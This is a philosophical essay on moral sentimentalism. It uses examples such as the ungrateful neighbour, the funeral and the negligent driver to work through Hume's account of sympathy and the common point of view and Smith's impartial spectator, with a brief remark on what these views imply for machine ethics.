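# Empathy as a Ground for Morality: Hume, Smith, Their Successors and Machine Ethics

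## What it means to ground morality in feeling

Moral sentimentalism is a family of views that treat feelings or emotions as fundamental to moral judgement, moral facts or moral knowledge. Its best-known versions come from the Scottish philosophers David Hume (1711–1776) and Adam Smith (1723–1790). Both traced moral judgement to sympathy, by which they meant coming to feel as another person feels, or as one would feel in that person's place. The main rival view, moral rationalism, holds that people tell right from wrong by reason, the faculty with which they also tell truth from falsehood. Nobody in the dispute denies that emotions influence moral judgements, as the philosopher Antti Kauppinen points out in *Sentimentalism* (2012). Sentimentalists make a stronger claim, though they differ considerably on what it is.

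The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) opens with a story told by Frans de Waal, who studies the social behaviour of apes. J., a handyman in a small French seaside town, spent a whole day installing a skylight in the roof of a neighbour he barely knew. The neighbour and his wife ate lunch without offering J. anything. His labour would normally have cost more than 600 euros, but he asked for no payment. A few days later the neighbour said it would be fun to take a scuba diving course together, which cost about 150 euros. J. said he would love to go but didn't have the money, so the neighbour went alone.

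Most people who hear this feel annoyed with the neighbour and think he acted wrongly. One natural explanation is that they notice he took a large favour and returned nothing, conclude that this was wrong, and then get annoyed. Sentimentalists hold instead that the judgment depends on the feeling.

### Four claims about the neighbour

The feeling might explain the judgement. People may come to think that the neighbour acted wrongly because conduct like his angers them, or because they are disposed to be angered by it. This claim is partly psychological, so experiments bear on it. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word such as "often". Their subjects then rated innocent actions as morally suspicious when the descriptions contained that word. This helps sentimentalists less than it seems to, since rationalists have always said that emotion distorts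 judgement. Joshua May, a philosopher critical of sentimentalism, also notes that stray emotions of this kind have only minor effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts more weight on the fact that people condemn the sorts of things that make them angry anyway, and that make apes angry too. It presents an argument that rationalists must treat this match as a coincidence. That seems too quick, because an unreturned favour is bad for the person who did it, and anger and reason might each have come to respond to that harm separately.

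Even if feeling explains the judgement, thought is still needed to reach it. Nobody can resent the neighbour without first working out what J.'s day was worth and seeing that the scuba course was a chance to repay him. Hume himself says that a good deal of reasoning must often come before the sentiment.

A bolder claim is that feelings constitute the judgement. On this view, thinking that the neighbour acted wrongly is, at least in part, having an attitude against what he did, which is more like a desire than a factual belief. This would help explain why moral judgements seem to motivate people. Someone who sincerely thinks the neighbour behaved badly will usually be cooler towards him and less inclined to act that way, and it is hard to see how a factual belief could have these effects without some desire as well. Philosophers usually classify a milder view under the same heading, on which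 the judgement is a belief about feelings, for instance that the neighbour's conduct would anger any fair-minded onlooker.

Another question is what makes the judgement true. Some sentimentalists hold that feelings determine the moral facts, so that wrongness resembles being funny or disgusting. Rotten food is disgusting because of how human beings respond to it, but a diner with a cold can be mistaken about whether the fish is rotten. In the same way, the neighbour's conduct would be wrong because it causes resentment in suitable observers, or because it merits resentment, and a particular listener could still misjudge it.

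Lastly, feelings might justify moral beliefs. Resentment would be evidence of wrongness, much as a door's looking red is evidence that it is red. Michael Brady, a philosopher of emotion, objects that people do not treat their emotions as evidence. A listener asked why the neighbour was wrong would mention the lunch and the scuba course, and would sound odd saying "because he annoys me". Defenders can reply that the annoyance is what lets the listener see these as reasons against the man. If so, the feeling could justify the belief without anyone citing it.

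A thoroughgoing sentimentalist accepts some version of all four claims, but Kauppinen stresses that one can accept only some of them. In the neighbour example, a tired listener might feel nothing and still say that the man acted wrongly. Shaun Nichols, a present-day sentimentalist, can allow for this. On his account, people treat a rule as moral when it forbids acts they would react badly to even without the rule. They can later apply the rule without feeling anything, so feeling explains their judgement but is not part of it.

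Sabine Roeser holds that emotions are direct apprehensions of moral facts, and that these facts do not depend on anyone's emotions. On her view, anger at the neighbour reveals a wrongness that was already there, so feelings justify the belief but do not make it true. Conversely, wrongness might simply be whatever would anger an informed and impartial observer, even though ordinary speakers have no such thing in mind, much as people talked about water for millennia before anyone had heard of hydrogen. An expressivist, who thinks that moral sentences voice attitudes rather than report them, can say that the judgement is an attitude while denying that the neighbour would have done nothing wrong if everybody stopped minding. Someone impressed by the hypnosis experiment might accept that feelings explain moral judgements and conclude that people should trust those judgements less.

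The case of the tired listener is therefore an objection to any view that equates a moral judgement with what someone feels at that moment, but not to Nichols's view.

"Sentimentalism" is also the name of a view about conduct. In *Sentimentalist Virtue Ethics*, Frazer and Slote distinguish theories of how people judge from theories of what is worth approving, and they count a theory of the second kind as sentimentalist if it locates virtue in warm motives such as benevolence. Hutcheson and Hume held sentimentalist theories of both kinds. Smith explained judgement by feeling but took virtue to be propriety, which means having feelings that suit the situation. Christian and Buddhist teaching on compassion praises warm motives but has no worked-out theory of moral judgement.

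### Empathy and its relatives

None of the four claims is specifically about empathy. Anger, guilt or disgust could play the role they give to feeling, and in the case of J., listeners may not share any feeling of his. De Waal describes him as extremely nice. Perhaps what happened didn't bother him, in which case the listeners' anger doesn't copy anything he felt. A sentimentalist who wants to base morality on empathy therefore has to show more than the four claims, and has to say which of several things they mean by "empathy".

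The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* uses a funeral to tell them apart, and a similar example works here. A child has died. The mother sits in the front row, and a man who knows her slightly sits further back.

In emotional contagion, a person catches a feeling from others without thinking about where it came from. He may become sad simply because the people in the room are sad, or start to panic in a panicking crowd. Newborns who cry when they hear another newborn cry probably show it too, since they cannot yet properly distinguish themselves from others.

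In affective empathy, the man feels something like the mother's grief because she feels it. He knows that the grief is hers, and his own sadness is also about the death of her child. Cognitive empathy is knowing or modelling what she feels, with or without sharing it. After thirty years of funerals, the undertaker may be very good at this and feel nothing. In perspective-taking, the man imagines going home, as she will, to the child's empty bedroom. People often learn what another person feels in this way, and often begin to feel it themselves, but they can also learn it by inference alone, as the undertaker does. Empathic concern, or compassion, is a feeling directed at the mother's welfare. The man wants her pain to ease, and he can want this without grieving himself.

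Researchers disagree about how closely two people's feelings must match for affective empathy. Some require very similar states. The psychologist Martin Hoffman requires only that the empathiser's feelings fit the other person's situation better than the empathiser's own. By his standard, an adult who feels sad while watching a child play happily is empathising if the adult knows that the child is seriously ill. A listener could likewise empathise with J. even if J. never minded.

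These states often occur together, which is one reason early psychologists treated them as one, but affective empathy does not reliably produce concern. The man at the funeral may feel so overwhelmed that he only wants to leave the building. Psychologists call this personal distress, and its focus is his own discomfort rather than her grief. People in the helping professions, who see misery every day, sometimes stop feeling concern altogether. Conversely, a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough for concern. Evidence that one of these states matters to morality is therefore not enough to show that the others do.

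The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Before then, the usual word was "sympathy". Hume and Smith used "sympathy" for emotional contagion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* notes, and also for affective empathy. Smith used it mainly for the feeling that comes from perspective-taking. They did not use it for cognitive empathy alone, so an undertaker who understands the mourners' grief without feeling it does not sympathise in their sense. They also did not use it for empathic concern, which is what "sympathy" now often means.

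The undertaker's knowledge without feeling is also why the subject comes up in machine ethics. This field studies whether and how machines themselves, rather than the people who build and use them, could judge or act morally. A program might model what people feel and predict what they would condemn while feeling nothing. For a rationalist, this need not prevent it from making moral judgements. But if feelings constitute moral judgement, the program could only report the verdicts of others.

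### Self-love, reason and the moral sense

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith sorted earlier accounts of approbation, the period's word for the feeling of moral approval, by whether they traced it to self-love, reason or sentiment.

Thomas Hobbes grounded morality in self-love. He argued that people cannot survive outside society, which virtue holds together and vice disturbs, so each person likes virtue and dislikes vice for the sake of his own safety. Bernard Mandeville, a physician and satirist, offered a more cynical version in *The Fable of the Bees*. He claimed that clever rulers had used statues and eulogies to flatter people into public spirit, because public-spirited people are useful.

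Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746) replied that what people approve of differs too often from what benefits them for this to be right. People admire the courage of their enemies and the good deeds of the long dead. A traveller who digs up an ancient treasure has gained more from the miser who buried it than from any hero of antiquity, but does not admire the miser for it. A cheating partner and a falling beam may do a person the same damage, but the person resents only the partner. The story of J. supports the same point, since no reader stands to lose by the neighbour's meanness.

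Followers of Hobbes explained that when people applaud a Roman statesman, they imagine how they would have fared under him. Smith thought these writers were struggling to describe something else, which was people's sympathy with the gratitude or resentment of those the statesman actually helped or harmed.

The rationalists attacked a different doctrine of Hobbes's, that the sovereign's law settles what is right. Ralph Cudworth argued that no law could do that. Either obeying the law is right, in which case something was right before the law existed, or obeying it is morally indifferent, in which case the law cannot make anything right. Samuel Clarke (1675–1729), the leading rationalist of the next generation, held that some actions fit a situation and others do not, that these relations are eternal, and that reason grasps them much as it grasps relations between numbers. On this view, taking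 a day's work from a man and giving him nothing in return is unfitting, whatever anybody feels about it.

Against this, Hutcheson argued that reason can tell people which action will serve an end, but not which ultimate ends to have. Smith gave reason a larger role. He agreed that it arrives at the general rules of morality by induction from many cases, and that most everyday judgements rely on those rules. But he held that the individual cases have to please or displease somebody before there is anything to generalise from. Reason can make a thing agreeable only as a means to something else, so only feeling can make something agreeable for its own sake. Hume added the argument that reason alone moves nobody to act. Rationalists in the tradition of Immanuel Kant deny the shared premise that reason cannot settle ultimate ends, because they believe in a kind of practical reasoning that does.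 Kauppinen, writing about Hume's version, thinks they need to show why that process counts as reasoning. The argument is better read as a challenge to rationalists than as a refutation of their view.

The Earl of Shaftesbury (1671–1713) had proposed a source of morality other than self-love or reason. He held that creatures capable of reflection have feelings about feelings. A person who notices the pity or gratitude behind an action comes to like that feeling, and this liking is "another kind of Affection towards those very Affections themselves". For Shaftesbury, this reflective liking is the sense of right and wrong. It is natural to human beings, although contrary habit and custom can displace it. However kind a dog is, it is not virtuous, because it cannot reflect on its kindness and act on the feeling that results.

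Hutcheson turned the suggestion into a theory. He defined a sense as a disposition of the mind to receive certain ideas regardless of the will. People cannot choose to approve of treachery, just as they cannot choose to find honey bitter, so he concluded that approval comes from a sense, which he called the moral sense. He held that it mostly approves of a calm desire for the happiness of others, and that small children show it as soon as they begin to respond to actions. He thought a benevolent creator had given human beings this sense and made it favour kindness over cruelty, and he did not try to break it down into simpler abilities.

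Smith admired Hutcheson and thought this part of his theory a mistake. Eyesight is neither black nor white, and Hutcheson accepted the parallel: the moral sense is itself neither good nor evil, so that a man born to approve of cruelty would be strange and inconvenient but not wicked. Smith asks his readers to picture a man cheering at a barbarous execution that some tyrant has ordered. They would, he thinks, detest him even more than the tyrant, who at least may have had jealousy or fear to drive him. Smith also denies that approval is one recognisable feeling, as anger is. Approving of tenderness softens a person, approving of greatness of mind elevates him, and the two have nothing in common that Smith can find. (Hutcheson might have said that Smith had not looked hard enough; it is difficult to settle such things by introspection.)

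Smith's last argument against a separate moral sense lists four sources of approval: sympathy with the motives of the person who acted, sympathy with the gratitude of those he helped, awareness that he kept to a general rule, and the pleasure people take in any useful arrangement. Smith offers to credit the moral sense with whatever is left in any case of approval once these are removed, if someone will tell him what it is. Everybody already agrees that sympathy exists, so a theory that can explain approval with it needs no new faculty. Hume had attempted such a theory twenty years earlier, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), with a different account of how sympathy works.

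## Hume: sympathy passes on feelings, and a shared viewpoint corrects them

Before Hume could explain moral approval by sympathy, he had to show that reason does not already explain it. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book 3 of the *Treatise*, relies mainly on the effect that morality has on conduct:

1. Moral opinions influence what people feel and do.
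2. Reason alone never has this influence.
3. So moral opinions do not come from reason alone.

Hume appeals to common experience to show that moral opinions influence what people do. People hold back from some actions because they think them unjust, and make themselves do others because they think them obligatory. If moral opinions had no such influence, he argues, there would be little point in teaching morality.

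Hume's claim about reason depends on his view that reason discovers truth and falsehood, either by comparing ideas, as in arithmetic, or by working out matters of fact, chiefly what causes what. Neither kind of discovery moves a person who doesn't care about the result. Someone who learns that a fruit is bitter will leave it on the tree only because he dislikes bitterness. Hume adds that a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent anything, so it cannot be false and reason cannot contradict it. When a man wants another drink but stops himself, Hume would say that another passion, perhaps a settled concern for his health, overcame the desire, though the man may credit reason. Hume later wrote that what people popularly call reason is "a general and a calm passion".

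The best rationalist reply concerns the claim about moral opinions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes, the argument seems to need moral opinions to move people without help from any further passion, and Hume offers no support for this. Suppose a woman finds a wallet, works out by reasoning that keeping it would be wrong, and returns it. If she also wants to do what is right, that desire could have moved her to act on the opinion she reached by reasoning. We can't tell from common experience whether it did or whether the opinion moved her by itself.

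Hume grants elsewhere that believing something will hurt can produce an aversion to it. If so, it is unclear why believing something is wrong could not do the same. He cannot rule this out in advance, because on his own theory only experience shows what causes what.

Hume uses that theory of causation against Clarke, who thought that the eternal fitness of actions binds every rational being, including God. "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it," Hume writes, so Clarke must prove that seeing the fitness of an action would move every rational mind. No one can prove such a causal connection without experience. The demand is fair, but a more modest rationalist could quote the same line against Hume, since it seems to allow moral knowledge without motive, which his own argument has to rule out.

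Hume has a separate argument against Clarke's relations. An oak drops an acorn, and the sapling grows and kills the parent tree. The two trees stand in the same relation as a father and the son who murders him, since in both cases the parent gave life to the offspring that killed it, yet nobody blames the sapling. A rationalist will say that the son chose to kill. Hume answers that the choice only causes the killing and adds no new relation. This isn't very convincing, because intending a man's death looks like a relation to that man, and one that no sapling can have.

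### How a feeling passes from one person to another

If approval comes from sympathy, other people's pleasures and pains must become the spectator's own. Hume explains how this happens in *Of the love of fame*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*. He divides the contents of the mind into impressions, which include sensations and passions, and ideas, the fainter copies that people think with. He holds that the two differ only in liveliness. Being afraid is an impression and thinking about fear is an idea, so if the thought became lively enough, it would be fear.

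Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, imagines being present at one of "the more terrible operations of surgery", performed in his day without anaesthetic. Before the operation begins, the assistants lay out the bandages and heat the irons, and the patient shows his dread. An onlooker sees only the signs and causes of this dread, and infers from them what the patient must be feeling. This gives him an idea of the patient's fear. Hume holds that everyone always has an extremely lively impression of himself, and that liveliness spreads from a perception to whatever the mind associates with it. The onlooker associates the patient with himself because the patient is a fellow human being and is close by, so his idea of the patient's fear grows livelier. When it is lively enough, it becomes "the very passion itself", and the onlooker feels afraid.

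The undertaker has an idea of the mourners' grief, but the idea doesn't become a feeling. Hume's mechanism doesn't readily explain why, since the undertaker is as human as the other people at the funeral and stands closer to the mother than most of them.

Resemblance, nearness and causation transfer the liveliness. All human beings resemble one another in body and mind, and a shared language, country or temperament adds to the resemblance. Nearness matters because the feelings of people far away have little influence. Causation is involved when people infer a feeling from its causes and effects, and Hume also counts family ties as a kind of causal connection. He thinks long acquaintance has a similar effect.

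He supports this with the case of a man from a good family who has lost his money. Such men often leave home to do menial work among strangers. The strangers look down on him and his relations still do, but his relations are now far away and the people nearby are unrelated to him. Neither group's contempt affects him as strongly as the contempt of relations living nearby did. Hume also mentions that the strangers don't know how far he has fallen, which might explain most of his relief without the theory.

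Sayre-McCord, in *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment*, considers it implausible that an idea and a feeling differ only in liveliness. This seems right, since a person can be vividly aware of a friend's jealousy without feeling any. But he argues that Hume's account of approval doesn't need this claim. It is enough if thinking of other people's pleasures regularly gives pleasure and thinking of their pains regularly gives pain, even if the idea of jealousy never turns into jealousy. The pain does have to come from sympathy. If someone gets a headache at the thought of an angry colleague because the colleague will be difficult to deal with, the idea of anger has caused pain, but not through sympathy.

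Hume also describes a principle contrary to sympathy: people judge things by comparison, very often with themselves. Another person's pain can therefore please them because it makes their own situation look better, and another person's happiness can hurt them because it makes their own situation look worse.

Hume, in *Of greatness of mind*, uses the example of a ship in a storm to explain when we respond to others' suffering by comparison and when by sympathy. A man on dry land tries to enjoy his safety by thinking about sailors in bad weather, but the thought is too faint to give him much pleasure. If he stands on the shore and sees a distant ship in danger of striking a sandbank, he feels his own safety much more keenly. But if the storm drives the ship so close that he can see the horror on people's faces and hear friends saying goodbye, he can't enjoy the contrast. Nobody, Hume says,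 has "so savage a heart" as to do so. Comparison works best with a moderately lively idea, while sympathy needs a livelier one because it has to turn the idea into a feeling.

Distance is therefore a more serious problem for a morality of sympathy than it might seem. People may feel too little about very distant suffering, and suffering at a middle distance may even please them.

### From shared pleasure to approval

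Hume thinks that people approve of characters rather than single actions, which matter only as signs of a lasting trait. Generosity, for example, tends to please the people who benefit from it. A spectator who thinks about the trait forms an idea of their pleasure, and sympathy turns that idea into a pleasure of his own. He connects this pleasure with the trait that causes it, so the trait pleases him. In the right conditions, that pleasure is approval. Disapproval is the uneasiness that arises in the same way from a cruel or treacherous character.

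Hume's argument for this depends on the principle that a means can please only someone whom the end pleases. The happiness of strangers does not serve the spectator's own interest, so if he likes the traits that promote it, Hume concludes that sympathy must make their happiness agreeable to him. One of his examples is a stranger whose skill in business has got him out of great difficulties. Hume esteems the man at once. Because the skill chiefly benefits its owner, neither concern for the public nor any advantage to Hume explains the esteem, and Hume sees no other explanation than sympathy with the man.

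Hume ends up with four kinds of virtue, since a trait may be useful or immediately agreeable, either to other people or to its owner. He illustrates them in *Conclusion*, the closing section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), with a young man called Cleanthes, whose new father-in-law is receiving congratulations. One speaker praises Cleanthes for treating everyone fairly and kindly, and another for working hard at the law. A third has seen his wit in company. The last knows him better and admires the serenity he has kept through severe misfortunes.

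Comparison can also contribute to disapproval. An arrogant man's high opinion of himself spreads to the people around him by sympathy and makes them feel small beside him. A reader who knows him only from history then sympathises with their discomfort and disapproves of him. Hume calls this "a double rebound of the sympathy".

Many of people's feelings about one another's characters are not moral feelings. A general may dread the enemy commander's courage and still think it a virtue. His dread comes from what that courage may do to him, while his approval comes from considering it in general, without reference to his own interest. Hume counts only the second kind of feeling as moral. People easily confuse the two kinds and can have both at once. Hume says that people find an enemy city's fortifications beautiful because they are strong, even while wishing them destroyed.

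### Brutus, the servant and virtue in rags

Hume then raises two objections to his own theory. The first is that people sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with their countrymen than with foreigners, yet they give "the same approbation to the same moral qualities in China as in England". Since esteem doesn't vary with sympathy, it seems to come from something else. For example, a master may love a diligent and faithful servant more than Marcus Brutus, one of Julius Caesar's assassins, whom Hume admired as a patriot. But the master doesn't therefore say that the servant's character is more praiseworthy.

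Hume's quick answer is that all feelings vary with distance, so the objection would count equally against every other system. This is a reasonable reply to Hutcheson, whose moral sense also works by feeling, but it doesn't answer Clarke, because a relation grasped by reason need not seem weaker at a distance. Hume still has to explain how a judgement that rests on feeling can stay the same as the feeling varies.

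The other objection concerns people whose virtue benefits no one. Hume writes that "virtue in rags is still virtue" and that people admire it even in a dungeon or a desert. But if people approve of virtue because they share in the happiness it produces, they should not approve of it in a dungeon, where it produces none.

Hume replies that the imagination passes easily from a cause to its usual effect, even when something prevents the effect. A well-planned house pleases people who know that nobody will ever live in it. A strong, athletic man looks handsome even if he will spend the rest of his life in prison. In the same way, thinking of a kind character brings to mind the good it would normally do. People feel more pleasure when a good character also has the luck to help someone, but they do not call that character more virtuous, because they know how easily luck can change.

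One of Hume's own later arguments causes trouble for this reply. Followers of Hobbes explained our praise for ancient statesmen by the benefits we imagine receiving from them. Hume rejects this explanation in *Why Utility pleases* because no real feeling can come from "a known imaginary interest". But the benefits of the prisoner's kindness are imaginary too, and his admirers know it. Hume could answer that the Hobbesian spectator remains aware of his real interest, which may even conflict with the imaginary one. This difference is perhaps not enough, since the prisoner's admirers also remain aware that he is helping nobody.

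### The common point of view

Hume deals with both variations, in distance and in luck, by having people judge from a shared standpoint. Each person stands in a different position towards everybody else, and that position keeps changing, as when a stranger becomes a friend. If everyone praised and blamed only from his own position, people would constantly contradict each other and their own earlier opinions. So they look for "some common point of view" from which a character will appear the same to all of them. Hume compares this to judging a face. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody says it has become less beautiful, because people know how it would look from nearby.

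Hume's shared viewpoint is that of the people who deal with the person being judged. Someone judging Brutus should sympathise with his family, friends and fellow citizens, and consider how a character like his usually affects such people. The judge should assess his own servant in the same way, so it doesn't matter that the servant works for him or that Brutus lived eighteen centuries earlier. For the man in the dungeon, the judge should ignore his bad luck and consider how his character would ordinarily affect those around him.

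Hume chooses this standpoint because people need a fixed standard when they talk to one another about characters. But any fixed standard would meet that need, even judging everybody by how useful they were to the king. Hume answers that spectators' own interests differ, and that only the interests of the person being judged and of the people connected with him look the same to every spectator. This is a better explanation of why spectators ignore their own advantage than of why they stop at the person's own circle. A merchant might be delightful to everyone he meets while his business ruins people he will never see. Counting those people as connected with him makes the standpoint harder to occupy, because it then takes in a great many people, but leaving them out makes the merchant look better than he should. Hume's appeals to the good of mankind suggest he would want to count them.

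### What the correction changes

It isn't clear whether taking up the common point of view changes what people feel or only what they say. Hume writes that experience teaches a method of "correcting our sentiments, or at least, of correcting our language", where we correct only our language if the feelings are too stubborn to change.

Hume's text gives some support to the reading that our feelings really change when we take the common viewpoint. He says that the interests visible from that viewpoint "alone produce that particular feeling or sentiment, on which moral distinctions depend". On this reading, the master who sympathises with the people around Brutus comes to feel a real pleasure in Brutus's character, though it is calmer than his affection for his servant.

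Other passages suggest that only the judgement changes. Hume says that people blame a crime in a history book as much as one in their own neighbourhood, by which he means that they know the old crime would arouse equally strong disapproval if it were as close. On this reading, the master still loves his servant more, but he calls Brutus the better man because he knows how he would have felt about Brutus had they met.

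This matters for the motivation argument because a belief about what one would feel in another position is a belief about causes and effects, and Hume said that such beliefs could not move anyone by themselves. Reason could reach this belief, given some past experience of approving and disapproving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four main interpretations of what Hume takes a moral judgement to be, including a bare feeling and a factual belief that a trait is apt to cause approval in a suitable spectator. The master's verdict on Brutus looks more like the belief than the feeling.

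Hume again appeals to the calm passions. People often say that reason requires them to be impartial even when their feelings are not, and he thinks that this "reason" is itself a calm tendency of the passions, which comes from taking a more distant view. A weak feeling would then lie behind the verdict and could sometimes affect what people do. This is plausible for a reader who feels at least some horror at an ancient massacre, but less plausible for a tired magistrate hearing the fortieth case of the day. Hume would do better to admit that the magistrate's judgement is a belief, which depends on feelings the magistrate and others have had on other occasions.

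### Humanity in the later *Enquiry*

When Hume rewrote his moral theory in the *Enquiry*, he dropped his account of how ideas turn into passions. He still describes people who weep at the theatre or suffer along with a man who stutters, and still calls this "sympathy". But he now relies more on a general sentiment of humanity, which makes people prefer the happiness of others to their misery. In the terms of the previous section, this moves him from affective empathy towards empathic concern. Hume says that a principle confirmed by experience should not be rejected just because nobody can explain where it comes from.

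Hume argues for a sentiment of humanity with cases like Hutcheson's, in which people approve of something that does them no good. He tells of an Athenian politician who got a rival banished, then secretly followed him and offered him money to live on in exile. The banished man lamented having to leave a city where even his enemies were so generous. He admired the virtue of someone who had just ruined him, and readers two thousand years later admire it too, with nothing to gain. Hume adds that even a very selfish man would not tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement.

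In the *Enquiry*, Hume is willing to suppose the generous sentiments "insufficient to move even a hand or finger of our body", so long as they produce a cool preference for what helps mankind over what harms it. This is a surprisingly modest claim from someone who had argued in the *Treatise* that morals must come from feeling because they move people to act. Avarice and ambition are strong enough, but Hume rejects them as foundations of morality because they point each person towards different things and leave him indifferent to most of mankind. The sentiment of humanity makes everyone favour the same conduct, and extends to people in any country or age.

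Hume keeps the common point of view and now connects it with the meaning of words. A man who calls someone his enemy or rival speaks of his own situation, and nobody else need feel the same way. If he calls the person vicious or depraved, he expects his listeners to agree, so he has to set aside his private situation and appeal to a point of view he shares with them.

Hume asks what would follow if he were wrong to trace moral approval to humanity and sympathy. He thinks his list of virtues would still be correct, because people would still praise the traits that are useful or agreeable to their owners or to others. Sympathy is his explanation of why they praise those traits. He didn't expect to have to give up that explanation, however, because he found it almost impossible to conceive of someone approving of a thing for serving an end while caring nothing about the end.

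## Smith: imagining another's situation, and the impartial spectator

In Hume's *Treatise*, an onlooker infers what someone feels and then comes to feel it too. Smith thinks the onlooker first has to imagine being in the other person's situation. A man whose brother is on the rack cannot perceive his brother's pain. He can only imagine lying there himself, and he has only his own sensations to draw on. Since being in such pain would distress him, imagining it distresses him too, though less.

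Smith supports this with examples of bodily reactions. People who see a blow about to fall on someone's leg pull back their own. A crowd watching a slack-rope dancer twists and balances as the dancer does. These examples are weak evidence, because the crowd can see the dancer and may be copying him. Smith has better evidence in cases where a visible passion fails to spread, or where the spectator feels something the other person doesn't.

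### The situation and the passion

Smith observes that seeing someone's anger is not enough to make us share it. Suppose a woman comes across a man shouting furiously in the street. She is more likely to turn against him than to share his anger. She doesn't know what provoked him, so she cannot imagine being in his position, but she can see the people he is shouting at and easily imagines being in theirs. If she learns that one of them has just robbed him, she may begin to feel angry on his behalf.

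Grief and joy seem to spread from the face alone. Smith explains that a sad face suggests some misfortune, and that this vague idea affects people only slightly until they ask what happened. This explanation can't be right for newborns who cry when they hear another newborn cry, since they have no idea of misfortune. Sayre-McCord thinks that adults, too, sometimes catch a mood without imagining themselves in any situation. Smith's account therefore covers only part of what he and Hume called sympathy, but that part includes the kind he needs for approval, which depends on knowing what a feeling is about.

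In other cases the spectator feels something that the other person does not. People blush for a rude man who is not embarrassed himself. They pity someone who has lost his reason, although he may be laughing and singing. Smith says they imagine being in that condition while somehow keeping enough of their reason to see how bad it is, which he admits is perhaps impossible. People even pity the dead for lying in the cold, shut out from conversation and soon forgotten, though none of this can trouble a dead person. They do so by lodging "our own living souls in their inanimated bodies". Smith thinks the fear of death comes from this illusion, and that this fear makes people miserable but also does much to restrain them from injustice.

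Hume had noticed cases like these and explained them by general rules. People know what someone in such a situation usually feels, and their imagination supplies that feeling even when the person doesn't have it. So the cases don't refute him, but in explaining them he concedes that the situation can produce the spectator's feeling without the other person's passion.

With the madman and the dead, the spectator keeps his own mind and changes only his circumstances. Smith describes something different in the case of a father who has lost his only son. The consoler asks what he would suffer if he really were the father, rather than if he himself had a son who died. As Smith puts it in a phrase Sayre-McCord quotes, "I change persons and characters". Smith uses the case to show that sympathy is not disguised self-love. If the consoler were only imagining his own bereavement, his grief might be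 for himself.

Sayre-McCord points out that what the spectator feels can change completely depending on how much of himself he brings to the other person's situation. Smith gives no rule for how much to bring. If the woman in the street took on the shouting man's violent temper along with his situation, she would feel the same rage and could never find it excessive. But a bachelor who dislikes children will misjudge the father if he keeps his own character. Perhaps the spectator should take on the other person's attachments and history but not his faults of temper. Sensible people seem to do roughly this, but it requires them to know already which traits are faults. Frazer, in *Smith contra Slote*, reads Smith as asking the spectator to enter into the whole person, including his culture and upbringing. He adds that Smith never adequately explains how to do this with someone very different,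 and turns to the German philosopher J. G. Herder for help.

### Approval as agreement

Because spectators use imagination to arrive at their feeling, it can differ from that of the person they are watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy* treats this gap as crucial to Smith's theory, because it lets people think of a feeling as suited or unsuited to its situation. Smith can say of feelings what Clarke had said of actions, that some fit their situations and others don't, but he measures the fit by what a spectator would feel.

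Frazer divides the process into four steps. Suppose a man is still raging a month after being passed over for promotion. A colleague imagines being the man in that situation. She then feels, say, a sharp disappointment that fades after a week. She compares this with his anger, and finds his anger much stronger and longer-lasting. So she disapproves of it. If the two feelings had matched, she would have approved.

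Smith thinks that approving of another person's grief or anger as fitting its cause is simply noticing that one fully shares it. He argues from the case of opinions, where someone convinced by the same arguments as another person cannot help approving of that person's conviction. "I judge of your sight by my sight," he writes. He says the same of hearing, reason, resentment and love, and holds that nobody has any other way of judging these faculties in others.

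The comparison with opinions partly counts against Smith. A man may envy a successful neighbour, notice that his friend feels the same envy, and think badly of himself and his friend for it. Smith can answer that someone who didn't live next door would not share the envy, but that answer implies that moral approval requires more than agreement with whoever happens to be watching.

Smith also has to explain how people can approve of a feeling when they feel nothing themselves. A man in a serious mood can think a joke funny, and the company right to laugh, without laughing himself. A passer-by who hears that a weeping stranger has just lost his father approves of the stranger's grief, even if he is busy and feels almost nothing. Smith says the passer-by knows from experience that he would share the grief if he took the time to picture the stranger's situation fully, and that his approval rests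 on his awareness of this "conditional sympathy". This explains how the tired listener can still condemn J.'s neighbour. It also explains the undertaker better than Hume's theory did. The undertaker feels little because he is thinking about the cars and the flowers, but he can still judge the mother's grief entirely proper. Smith's account has the same problem as Hume's did with the magistrate, because such a judgement looks like a belief about what one would feel.

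Spectators never feel as strongly as the sufferer does, because they keep remembering that they themselves are safe. He badly wants them to share his feeling, and they can do so only if he lowers it to a level they can reach. So he in turn imagines how his trouble looks to them, which really does calm him. Smith thinks this works better with an acquaintance than with a friend, and better still with a group of strangers, because the sufferer expects less sympathy from people he knows less well. The feelings of sufferer and spectators never match exactly, but they come close enough for people to live together.

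Smith traces the virtues of kindness and humanity to the spectator's effort to feel more, and those of self-command to the sufferer's effort to feel less. Either effort has to be unusually great to count as virtue. An act can be perfectly proper without being virtuous, and Smith gives the example of eating when hungry.

### Merit, demerit and a broken leg

So far the spectator has judged only a feeling's propriety, Smith's term for how well it suits its cause. Smith distinguishes propriety from merit and demerit, which make an action deserve reward or punishment. These depend on the good or harm that the feeling behind the action "aims at, or tends to produce". People judge merit by sympathising with someone else, the person the action affects.

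A version of Frazer's negligent driver case illustrates both judgements. A driver reads a message on his phone, hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. A bystander first imagines being the driver. She finds that she would not have cared more about the message than about the road, so she cannot share his attitude and judges what he did improper. She then imagines being the cyclist, lying in the road because someone could not wait to read his phone, and she feels resentment. If the cyclist's resentment is about as strong, the bystander approves of it. Frazer explains that in approving of it, she disapproves of the driver in a further way, as someone who deserves punishment.

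The judgement of merit depends on the judgement of propriety. Suppose the driver had swerved to avoid a child who ran into the road. The cyclist would still have a broken leg and might be just as angry. But the bystander would have swerved too, and once she shares the driver's motive she can no longer go along with resentment against him, though she will still be sorry for the cyclist. Similarly, spectators don't much sympathise with gratitude towards a benefactor whose motive they cannot approve of.

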